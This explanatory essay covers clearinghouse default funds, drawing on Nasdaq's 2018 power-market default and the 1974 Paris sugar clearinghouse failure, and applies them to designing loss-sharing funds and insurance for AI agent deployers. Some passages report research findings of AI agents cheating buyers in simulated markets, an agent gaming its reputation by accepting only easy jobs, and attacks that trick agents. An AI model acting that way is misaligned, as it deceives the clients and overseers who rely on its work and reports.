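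Nasdaq had made two optimistic assumptions when it set the margin. It halved the margin on Aas's combined position because it expected German and Nordic prices to keep moving together, although his bet would lose money when they stopped doing so. It also charged nothing extra for the size of the position, which was large for a shrinking market. A portfolio manager cited in *High stakes* (Karagiannopoulos, 2018) said that one trader had held about half of the outstanding contracts for the first quarter of 2019. Anyone taking over a position that large would want a discount, so the clearinghouse could expect to lose more than the price change alone.

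Nasdaq demanded more margin on Monday, and Aas could not pay all of it. The clearinghouse declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning and invited four of the market's 166 members to bid in an auction. The winning bid left a loss that exceeded Aas's collateral by €114 million.

### Down the waterfall

| Layer, in order of use | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's margin and his own default fund contribution | Not public | All |
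| Nasdaq's first layer of capital | €7 million | All |
| Commodity members' default fund | €166 million | €107 million |
| Nasdaq's second layer of capital | About €19 million | None |
| A default fund shared with Nasdaq's other markets | Not stated | None |
| Further payments that members had guaranteed | Not stated | None |

The trader's own collateral is the first layer, so that people who take risks bear the cost. The clearinghouse's capital comes next, which gives the clearinghouse a reason to set margin carefully because it loses money before its other members do. The default fund then spreads any remaining loss among members, because few could afford to post enough collateral to cover every possible price change. The later layers draw on more of the clearinghouse's money and, if necessary, on members from other markets.

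Nasdaq's €7 million covered only 6% of the loss. FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018) reports that at an industry conference that autumn, Citigroup's Chris Perkins complained that spreading the other €107 million among members was "not defaulter pays". Matthias Graulich of the clearinghouse Eurex Clearing responded to calls for more clearinghouse capital by saying that putting up 10% of the default fund would cost his firm two years of profits. Both men's firms had a financial interest in who pays. A clearinghouse can't insure its members against every loss, but Nasdaq had so little of its own money at stake that its financial reason to charge Aas more was fairly weak.

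The members also had to refill the fund. Nasdaq sent the notices on Thursday, September 13, and had all the money by the following Monday. Each member paid about 68.2% of its previous contribution. The Finnish energy company Fortum owed some €20 million and Norway's Statkraft €5 million, according to SweetCrudeReports' *Energy firms, Nasdaq to prop up power market after trader default* (2018). Nasdaq temporarily added about €19 million of its own money, to be used before the members' money if another member failed within 90 days.

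The members eventually recovered much of what they had paid. Nasdaq gave them about €20 million and estimated their final losses at 250 to 350 million Swedish kronor, roughly €24 million to €33 million at the exchange rate at the time. Under the rules, anything recovered from Aas went to members before Nasdaq, which probably explains most of the rest of the recovery.

The fund was large enough partly because Nasdaq had recently increased it. Karagiannopoulos reports that it held €74 million in March, €133 million in June and €166 million from September 1. If it had still held €74 million, the first two shared layers would have left €33 million unpaid. Nasdaq's second layer of capital could have covered about €19 million of that, and members of its other markets might have had to pay the remaining €14 million.

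### Enough for the two largest members

The "cover 2" test requires a clearinghouse to be able to survive the simultaneous failure of its two largest members, meaning those whose failure would cause the biggest losses in extreme but plausible market conditions. International standards apply the test to large clearinghouses that operate in several countries or clear complex products, and EU law applies it to every clearinghouse.

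Suppose a clearinghouse estimates that its three riskiest members would lose $60 million, $45 million and $40 million beyond their collateral in a severe crisis. Its default fund and other resources must cover the two largest losses, which total $105 million. If it held exactly that much and all three members failed, it would be $40 million short and would have to ask the surviving members for more. This test works well for a crisis in which one or two firms fail, but it provides little information about one in which dozens fail.

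### What the Swedish regulator found

Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor, or about €30 million (*Warning and administrative fine*, 2021). The fine was more than four times the capital Nasdaq had set aside to absorb losses before its members' fund.

The regulator objected to the vetting mainly because required capital did not depend on risk. Every member in a category had to meet the same minimum, whatever the size of its positions. Nasdaq checked members' finances once a year, using their latest annual reports, and did not annually review their ability to manage their positions until late 2018.

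The auction had also left Nasdaq with more risk than its announcements suggested. Nasdaq had sold new contracts that mirrored Aas's, and kept his original contracts along with a set that mostly offset them. It told the market it had closed out the portfolio, but held both sets until June 2019. Nasdaq called the hedge perfect, although under its own margin model the combined position still required some collateral.

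The regulator separately found that a currency error dating from 2015 caused Nasdaq to collect about €50 million too little margin on one day in November 2018. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established a link between this error and the September losses. In its final decision, *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021), Finansinspektionen identified deficiencies in the margin calculations and the size of the default fund but closed the case because Nasdaq had a plan to correct them.

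Nasdaq appealed the fine and disputed several of the regulator's fundamental assessments (Buli, 2021). The Stockholm administrative court upheld the fine, according to PostTrade 360.

### Designing a fund for agents

A hub could set up a similar fund for jobs that agents fail to complete or do badly. The design below and its figures are invented.

The members are 100 deployers. A loss counts if a client or an outsider can prove that an agent's failure cost them money and the deployer has not paid. C's extra $60 for a replacement coder would qualify. The fund would exclude harms that money cannot repair. An evaluator would decide disputed claims, up to a limit for each deployer.

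The hub covers a loss first from the failed deployer's bond, then from that deployer's contribution to the fund. Next it uses a layer of its own capital, large enough to give it a reason to be careful about whom it admits. After that it draws on the other members' contributions. Each member also promises one further payment, up to a fixed maximum. The hub then tries to recover everything from the failed deployer.

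Sharing losses gives members a reason to be careless. Suppose a deployer could save $1,000 a year by skipping tests, but this would add $5,000 to the fund's expected losses. If 100 members split those losses equally, the deployer would pay only $50. If it had to bear the first 20% of its own losses and the members split the rest, skipping the tests would cost it $1,040 on average, slightly more than it would save.

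The hub should also cap the value of the jobs a deployer can accept at what its finances can support, and check both the jobs and the finances throughout the year. Nasdaq did neither adequately with Aas. Deployers whose agents take greater risks should pay larger contributions. The clearinghouse ICE Clear U.S. can penalize members that refuse to bid in an auction by using their default fund contributions before everyone else's. A hub could apply the same penalty to members that conceal a fault in the model they use.

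### Independent failures and a shared fault

Suppose each of the 100 deployers has a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs clients $100,000 beyond its bond. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If failures are independent, the chance of more than six in one year is about 0.4%, so a fund of $600,000, or $6,000 per member, would cover the losses in almost every year. For simplicity, this estimate leaves out the hub's capital and the further payments.

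Now suppose 80 deployers use the same AI model. There is a 1% chance each year that a fault in the model makes all 80 fail. Each also has a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons, while the other 20 deployers keep their original 2% risk. The expected loss is still $200,000, but it is distributed very differently:

| | Independent failures | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |
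| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | About $650,000 | About $8.1 million |
| Share of that loss a $600,000 fund could pay | About 92% | About 7% |

Members could learn little from the fund's past losses about the risk of a fault in the shared model. There is a 90% chance that ten years would pass without such a fault, and losses in those years would average only $120,000. Members might reasonably ask why they were paying so much.

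The cover 2 test would also miss the problem, because the two largest members would account for only $200,000 of losses, which the fund could easily pay. A hub should group members by the model they use and estimate the losses if every member of a group failed together. Covering the 80 deployers in this example would take $8 million, or $80,000 from each of the hub's members, before counting any other failures. Few deployers would pay that to protect against an expected annual loss of $2,000.

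### Why adding members does not help

If members fail independently, the average loss per member in the worst 1% of years falls from about $6,500 with 100 members to about $2,400 with 10,000, and approaches the expected loss of $2,000 as the fund grows.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a shared fault prevents this. Let M be the loss per member when the fault occurs, averaged over all members, p the probability of the fault, and μ the expected loss from everything else. If τ is 99%, then 1 − τ is the worst 1% of years. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in those years approaches

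**M × p / (1 − τ) + μ**

provided p is no greater than 1 − τ. In the example, M is $80,000 because 80% of members lose $100,000 each. With p at 1% and μ at $1,200, the result is $81,200. A fund with 10,000 members would have 100 times as much money as one with 100, but it would also face 100 times the loss.

The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that new members share the model in the same proportion as existing ones. Recruiting deployers that use other models reduces the risk. If the 80 deployers were split equally among four models with independent faults, a fault would occur in about 4% of years instead of 1%, but each would cost $2 million instead of $8 million. The fund could cover any one fault with $20,000 per member.

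Different models may still fail together if they share training data or tools. Nagaraj and Lee also find that agents running different models can create a common risk by responding to one another, if they copy their peers more under stress. A deliberate attack is worse still, because a popular model becomes a more attractive target if the gain from an attack grows with the number of agents using the model while the cost stays the same.

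### The nuclear industry's second payment

The US nuclear industry has a fund for rare accidents too large for ordinary insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, the operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, whichever plant had the accident. Contributions for the roughly 95 US reactors could total around $15 billion.

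This arrangement spares operators from setting aside the second payment in advance and gives them a strong reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects plants and shares lessons between them. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs from that accident, all from the first layer, and no accident has required the second.

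Victims might have to wait for the money, since the act caps each reactor's annual payment at about $25 million. It also limits the industry's total liability, and Congress would decide what to do about larger losses. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the remaining risk.

For agents, the larger problem is that many deployers might be unable to pay. One reactor accident would probably leave more than 90 reactors earning money, although regulators might temporarily close similar plants. In the invented fund, a fault in the shared model would leave only 20 of the 100 deployers unaffected. If the hub asked all 100 for another $75,000 each but only those 20 could pay, it would collect $1.5 million. Together with the original $600,000, that would cover about a quarter of the losses. Deployers could also avoid the charge by closing and reopening under another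 name, which would be much harder for the owner of a licensed reactor.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Model developers could provide the money instead. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers of the most advanced models might form a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it covers. Their proposal is aimed at much larger events than abandoned coding jobs, including the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in economic output if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew coverage.

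A developer can investigate a fault in its own model and fix it for everyone, whereas the 80 deployers in the example can mostly only stop using the model. Members of a mutual would also have a reason to demand better safety from one another, as reactor operators do.

But there may be too few developers to share the risk. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If one of them caused a huge loss, the other two would bear most of the burden. The three are also competitors, so they may be reluctant to share details of their own faults with each other. Developers would also have to accept much more liability than they do now. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in this market's growth, though the report also has contributors from AI developers, universities and established insurers.

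### Pools, catastrophe bonds and governments

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (May 2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to handle a failure at a major model provider. Providers can promise to cover certain claims against their customers, mainly over intellectual property, and deployers can arrange a second model to fall back on. They consider these measures, rather than funds, the most immediately available. Having a second model directly reduces the common exposure in the invented example, as long as the fallback works.

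They consider a **mutual pool** of similar deployers the next most plausible option. Members could pay for routine losses themselves and buy outside insurance for larger ones. They would know their own industry and could set its safety standards, but if they used the same model, they would fail together. The pool would therefore need the outside insurance, which might make it unaffordable.

A **reinsurance pool** would combine money from many insurers, as pools in some countries do for terrorism. It could spread the losses from a model fault beyond the AI industry, especially if the insurers also had a lot of unrelated business. They would first have to agree on which AI users belong in the pool and which losses one provider's failure had caused. Otherwise, the insurers with the riskiest customers would be the most eager to join.

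A **catastrophe bond** raises money in advance from investors, who earn interest but lose some or all of their investment if a specified event occurs. For the invented fund, investors could put up $8 million and lose it if the shared model went offline for more than 24 hours. The money would be available even if every deployer failed, and it could be paid out quickly because the outage is measurable. But the bond would pay nothing if the model stayed online while misreading dates in thousands of spreadsheets. Leung and colleagues say such bonds don't exist for AI because there is no accepted trigger that closely matches insured losses.

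A **government backstop** would cover losses above an agreed amount. The US adopted one for terrorism after the September 11 attacks in 2001 led insurers to withdraw coverage. A government can borrow far more than a private pool can and recover the cost over many years. But a backstop may also encourage firms to take risks at taxpayers' expense, so insurers and deployers would have to bear a substantial first loss. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last option to form, partly because no AI disaster has yet created enough political pressure for one.

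No fund that shares losses among agents' deployers in this way appears to exist yet. Individual deployers can buy coverage. AIUC, Trout's employer, advertises up to $50 million, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. But none of the 26 insurance products and exclusions that Leung and colleagues examined covered the combined losses of many insured firms after a shared failure. Trout and colleagues consider losses from failures at model providers uninsurable for now and advise insurers to exclude them. Under a policy with that exclusion, A's insurer might pay C if A made an isolated mistake, but refuse if a fault in the model had stopped A and thousands of other agents at once.

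## The Paris clearinghouse failure of 1974: guarantees and weaker vetting

If an insurer will pay for A's mistakes, C has less reason to find out how careful A is. A clearinghouse's guarantee likewise gives traders less reason to check each other, so the clearinghouse must do that checking itself. In 1974, the clearinghouse of the Paris Commodity Exchange let one broker build up more than half of its open sugar contracts, and the broker's failure ruined the clearinghouse. Bignon and Vuillemey (2017), in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse*, reconstructed the collapse from French archives. They know of only two other clearinghouse failures, in Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987.

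### One broker's sugar

Between November 1973 and November 1974, the price of sugar rose from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a tonne, and small investors bought sugar futures, hoping the price would keep rising. The clearinghouse, the Caisse de Liquidation, dealt only with brokers, who were liable for their clients' losses. The largest broker, Nataf, held contracts for about 600 small investors. Nataf's share of the Caisse's open position grew from 9% in January to 32% in October and 56% by early December.

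The Caisse collected margin of about 10% of the sugar price, compared with 2% in London, and raised the amount as prices climbed. But it charged every broker the same rate, even though its rules allowed it to demand more from a particular broker. It also knew little about the investors whose money Nataf would need to meet a margin call.

Prices began to fall on November 21 and had dropped 21% by December 2. The exchange limited daily price falls to 300 francs. The price hit that limit seven times, and sellers could not find buyers. Some of Nataf's clients stopped paying margin once they had ordered a sale, even though the sale had not gone through. Others hadn't known they might have to pay more money. Similar price falls did not cause mass defaults in London and New York, where diversified financial institutions did much of the trading.

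### Waiting for the price to recover

Nataf's account went negative on November 25. Under the Caisse's rules this was a default, but the Caisse often tolerated short delays and Nataf had a good payment record. The Caisse waited until December 2, by which time Nataf's unpaid losses exceeded its initial margin. Meanwhile, against its own rules, the Caisse kept registering Nataf's trades, and nearly half of the orders were to buy more sugar.

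Bignon and Vuillemey attribute the delay to **risk-shifting**, in which a firm close to failure gambles because others will bear most of the loss if the gamble goes wrong. Suppose a clearinghouse has $30 million of its own money, and selling a failed member's contracts today would cost it $25 million. If it waits, it has an even chance of losing nothing because the price recovers, and an even chance of losing $80 million. Waiting raises the average loss from $25 million to $40 million. But the owners can't lose more than their $30 million, so waiting leaves them with $15 million on average instead of $5 million.

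The Caisse was in a similar position. At the price on December 2, it stood to lose 8.1 million francs of its 31.8 million in equity. Another 300-franc fall would have wiped out the rest.

The Caisse then gambled twice more, first by pressing for an emergency closure of the sugar market. Under Article 22 of the market's rulebook, a closure meant settling all contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days. That was about 7,400 francs, some 1,200 above the latest price, and would have made Nataf solvent at the sellers' expense. The commerce minister suspended trading on December 3. Sugar firms offered to buy Nataf's whole position at the December 2 price, which would have limited the Caisse's loss to 8.1 million francs, but the Caisse refused and continued to rely on Article 22. By the time France's highest administrative court ruled against the closure in June 1975, sugar had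 fallen to 1,450 francs.

The Caisse gave up all its assets in the final agreement. Its large shareholders sold their shares for one franc each. Brokers' associations paid 28 million francs, and associations of sugar and beet producers paid 15 million so that the market could reopen. Sellers settled at 6,017 francs a tonne and gave up the much larger gains they would have made from the later fall in prices. The market reopened in January 1976 with a new clearinghouse.

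In the published version, Bignon and Vuillemey (2020) call these conflicts of interest the main cause of the failure and suggest more equity and ownership by members. Member control would not have been enough in Paris, because brokers betting on higher prices already dominated the Caisse's governance. In the 2017 version, Bignon and Vuillemey more specifically propose giving more say to firms that use the market to hedge against price changes, because those firms need it to stay open.

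### Why a guarantee discourages checking

There is strong evidence that the Paris clearinghouse failed to check its members, but weaker evidence that traders had stopped checking one another. The sugar producers had little reason to ask who was buying from them, since the Caisse guaranteed payment, but nobody knows how closely they would have checked their buyers without the guarantee.

The theoretical argument is simple. Suppose C can spend $5 to investigate A before hiring it, and this reduces the expected loss by $15.

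1. Without a guarantee, C keeps the whole $15 benefit, so the check is worthwhile.
2. With a full guarantee that 100 members fund equally, C's share of the benefit is 15 cents. It still pays the whole $5, so it doesn't check.
3. The other members face the same choice. If none of them checks, careless agents find work as easily as careful ones, and everyone pays for the extra failures.

If C must bear a fraction r of its own loss and n members share the rest equally, a check that costs c and saves s is worthwhile for C when

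**s × (r + (1 − r)/n) > c**

In the example, C would have to bear about a third of the loss.

Biais, Heider and Hoerova reached a similar conclusion in 2012. Pooling protects traders against isolated failures but not against many at once, so traders still need to look for sound partners. If nobody can observe how hard they look, they should keep some of the risk. In a model by Antinolfi, Carapella and Carli, lenders can pay for information about borrowers, and they may be better off without central clearing if its insurance would stop them from buying that information. Craig Pirrong objects that the clearinghouse itself may know less than specialist dealers about complex contracts and members' finances, and that firms whose risk it underestimates have a reason to trade more.

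One reply is that members who share losses will watch one another. The Caisse had no default fund of its own, so other brokers had no money in one to lose as Nataf grew. But the formula suggests that watching is worthwhile only for members who bear a large share of the losses, or when there are few members.

A better reply is that a central body can see positions across the whole market. No seller in Paris could have known from its own trades that Nataf held 56% of the market. Similarly, a hub can see all 20 jobs that A has accepted at once, while each client sees only its own. A hub can also check A once for $5, instead of 100 members spending a total of $500 on the same check. This is a strong case for central checking, but the Caisse could see Nataf's position and did not act.

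Historical evidence also suggests that clearing helps. Bernstein, Hughson and Weidenmier studied the clearinghouse that the New York Stock Exchange opened in 1892. According to Bignon and Vuillemey's summary, they found that it significantly reduced counterparty risk, the spread of failures between firms, and the volatility of returns. However, this clearinghouse netted members' trades without guaranteeing them, so the study supports netting but doesn't show how a guarantee affects vetting.

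### A public register of agents

A hub that relied on public identities and ratings instead of inspecting agents would find few usable records under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for publishing both. Many agents have registered, but Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. Many of the rest were placeholders.

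The ratings were worse. Almost anyone can rate an agent without having hired it, except its owner or operator. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The ratings also measure different things, from scores out of five to revenue in dollars.

A plain average of these ratings is extremely easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

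(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. On Base, submitting a rating typically cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have no valid rating. Unrelated people can fund their wallets from the same exchange, so a shared source doesn't prove manipulation, but many of the flagged groups also reused the same scores and labels.

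The standard's specification warns against unfiltered averages and leaves others to build better scores. A hub would be well placed to build them because it knows which agents have traded. It could accept ratings only from paying clients, limit each client's influence, and use the median, which an attacker could control only by submitting about half the ratings. Genuine ratings can still mislead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, and proposes separate credentials for different kinds of work.

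### How agents choose partners

If a hub left the choice of partner to its members, their agents would often be the ones choosing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. Every model the researchers tested favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time. Third offers rarely succeeded. The researchers warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

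When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the value their customers got fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Invented awards and reviews attracted extra payments from GPT-4o and two small open models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models are more than a year old, so current agents may well choose better. The market also kept no record of past purchases, so agents could not learn from a bad one.

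Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, let agents learn over 16 rounds. They used GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers in a market where only the seller knows what the buyer needs, as with a car repair. A big repair costs the seller 6 and a small one costs 2. If the seller charges 7 for the big repair and 3 for the small one, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie about which is necessary. If it charges 9 and 3, it earns more by recommending the big repair every time. A careful buyer could recognize the incentive to lie from the prices.

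The AI buyers paid attention to low prices, not to these incentives. Over the 16 rounds, most of them kept buying, and sellers with no instructions about fairness kept cheating them. Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. Two other changes worked much better. In single-round markets, a rule that sellers had to solve the buyer's problem brought every buyer into the market, though sellers could still overcharge. Instructions to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain nearly eliminated dishonesty. These results come from one model, but they suggest that a hub could learn more from an agent's instructions than from its ratings.

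Researchers have begun to study longer-lived markets. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets in which 100 agents trade, negotiate and rate one another for 30 days, and tests how safely the agents behave under deadline pressure or when told to exploit others.

### Insurers with a right to inspect

Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that an agent's insurer should be able to see the agent's instructions, which are normally private. The insurer locks up a stake on the agent's behalf and charges a premium. In return, the agent's deployer gives the insurer access to private logs, or to reports from a trusted execution environment, without making them public. Because the insurer loses its stake if the agent misbehaves, it has a reason to examine the agent before insuring it and to keep watching afterwards. One insurer might test whether outsiders can trick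 the agent, while another checks its spending limits.

If the agent harms a user, the user files a claim. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user and the insurer can each post a bond and take the dispute to an outside verifier, and the loser forfeits its bond. Hu and Chen prove that honest behavior is an equilibrium under certain conditions. As with a bond, the agent's deployer must stand to lose more than it could gain by misbehaving. Its possible losses include its future business and a deductible, the part of the user's loss that the deployer pays itself.

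The proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the insurer's stake always covers the loss. If a fault in a shared model led to claims far above the stake, the insurer would have little left to lose and a reason to delay paying, much like the Caisse. Hu and Chen have not tested the design, and they list shared models and collusion between insurers and agents among the problems still to solve.

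Inspection also matters for pricing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that if an insurer charges everyone the same, customers who use agents for safer work, such as document processing, subsidize those who use them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and then leave. The Caisse's uniform margin had a similar flaw. The agent insurer AIUC relies on an auditable safety standard for agents, according to Fortune (2025). But Trout and colleagues report that ordinary policies cover much of the risk from agents without pricing it, and the insurers behind those policies have probably not inspected the agents.

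### What a credit file leaves out

A credit file shows whether A's deployer pays its debts, but not whether A is the same agent as last week. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus the software that turns its output into actions and gives it tools and memory. The deployer can change any of these without changing A's name or its own finances.

| What can change | Why it matters | How a hub could check |
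|---|---|---|
| The AI model | A's record belongs to the old model | A signed report of the version from the model's provider or protected hardware |
| The instructions | New ones could tell A to exploit its clients | A cryptographic fingerprint of the approved text |
| Tools and access | A could do more damage | A current list of A's logins and permissions |
| Human approval | A may start acting without it | A test action that should require approval |
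| Workload | A may have more jobs than it can finish | The hub's own records, plus a declaration of outside work |
| Subcontractors | Another agent may be doing the work | A duty to name them, with spot checks |

The last row is closest to the Paris case. The Caisse knew Nataf but not the investors Nataf depended on, and a hub might likewise know A but not the agents A hires.

A fingerprint shows that the instructions have changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The hub could have A repeat some standard jobs after each change, though a short test would miss many problems. An agent that fails 10% of jobs has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. The hub should also limit the value of A's new jobs until A has a record in its new form.

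### Leaving some of the loss with the parties

Both A's deployer and C should bear part of the cost if A fails. If A abandons the code and a replacement costs C an extra $60, the hub could pay C $40 and recover the money from A's deployer. C would still have $20 at stake when it chose its next coder. C should also be free to claim that $20 from A's deployer, as long as recovery is uncertain enough that C still has a reason to choose carefully.

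The buyer should bear only a small share of the loss where it can't judge the seller. A loss of $20 gives C a reason to investigate A, but C still can't see A's instructions, and C's own agent might accept the first offer. The hub or an insurer is better placed to check A's software and total workload, while C knows more about whether A suits this particular job.

The hub also needs its own money at stake and less freedom to delay action. It could charge a larger bond to any deployer responsible for more than 10% of its guarantees, a level Nataf had passed by April 1974. It could automatically suspend a deployer's new jobs after a missed bond payment, with a short grace period for technical delays. If a deployer's losses threatened the hub's own capital, someone other than the hub's owners should decide whether to accept an offer for the deployer's unfinished jobs.
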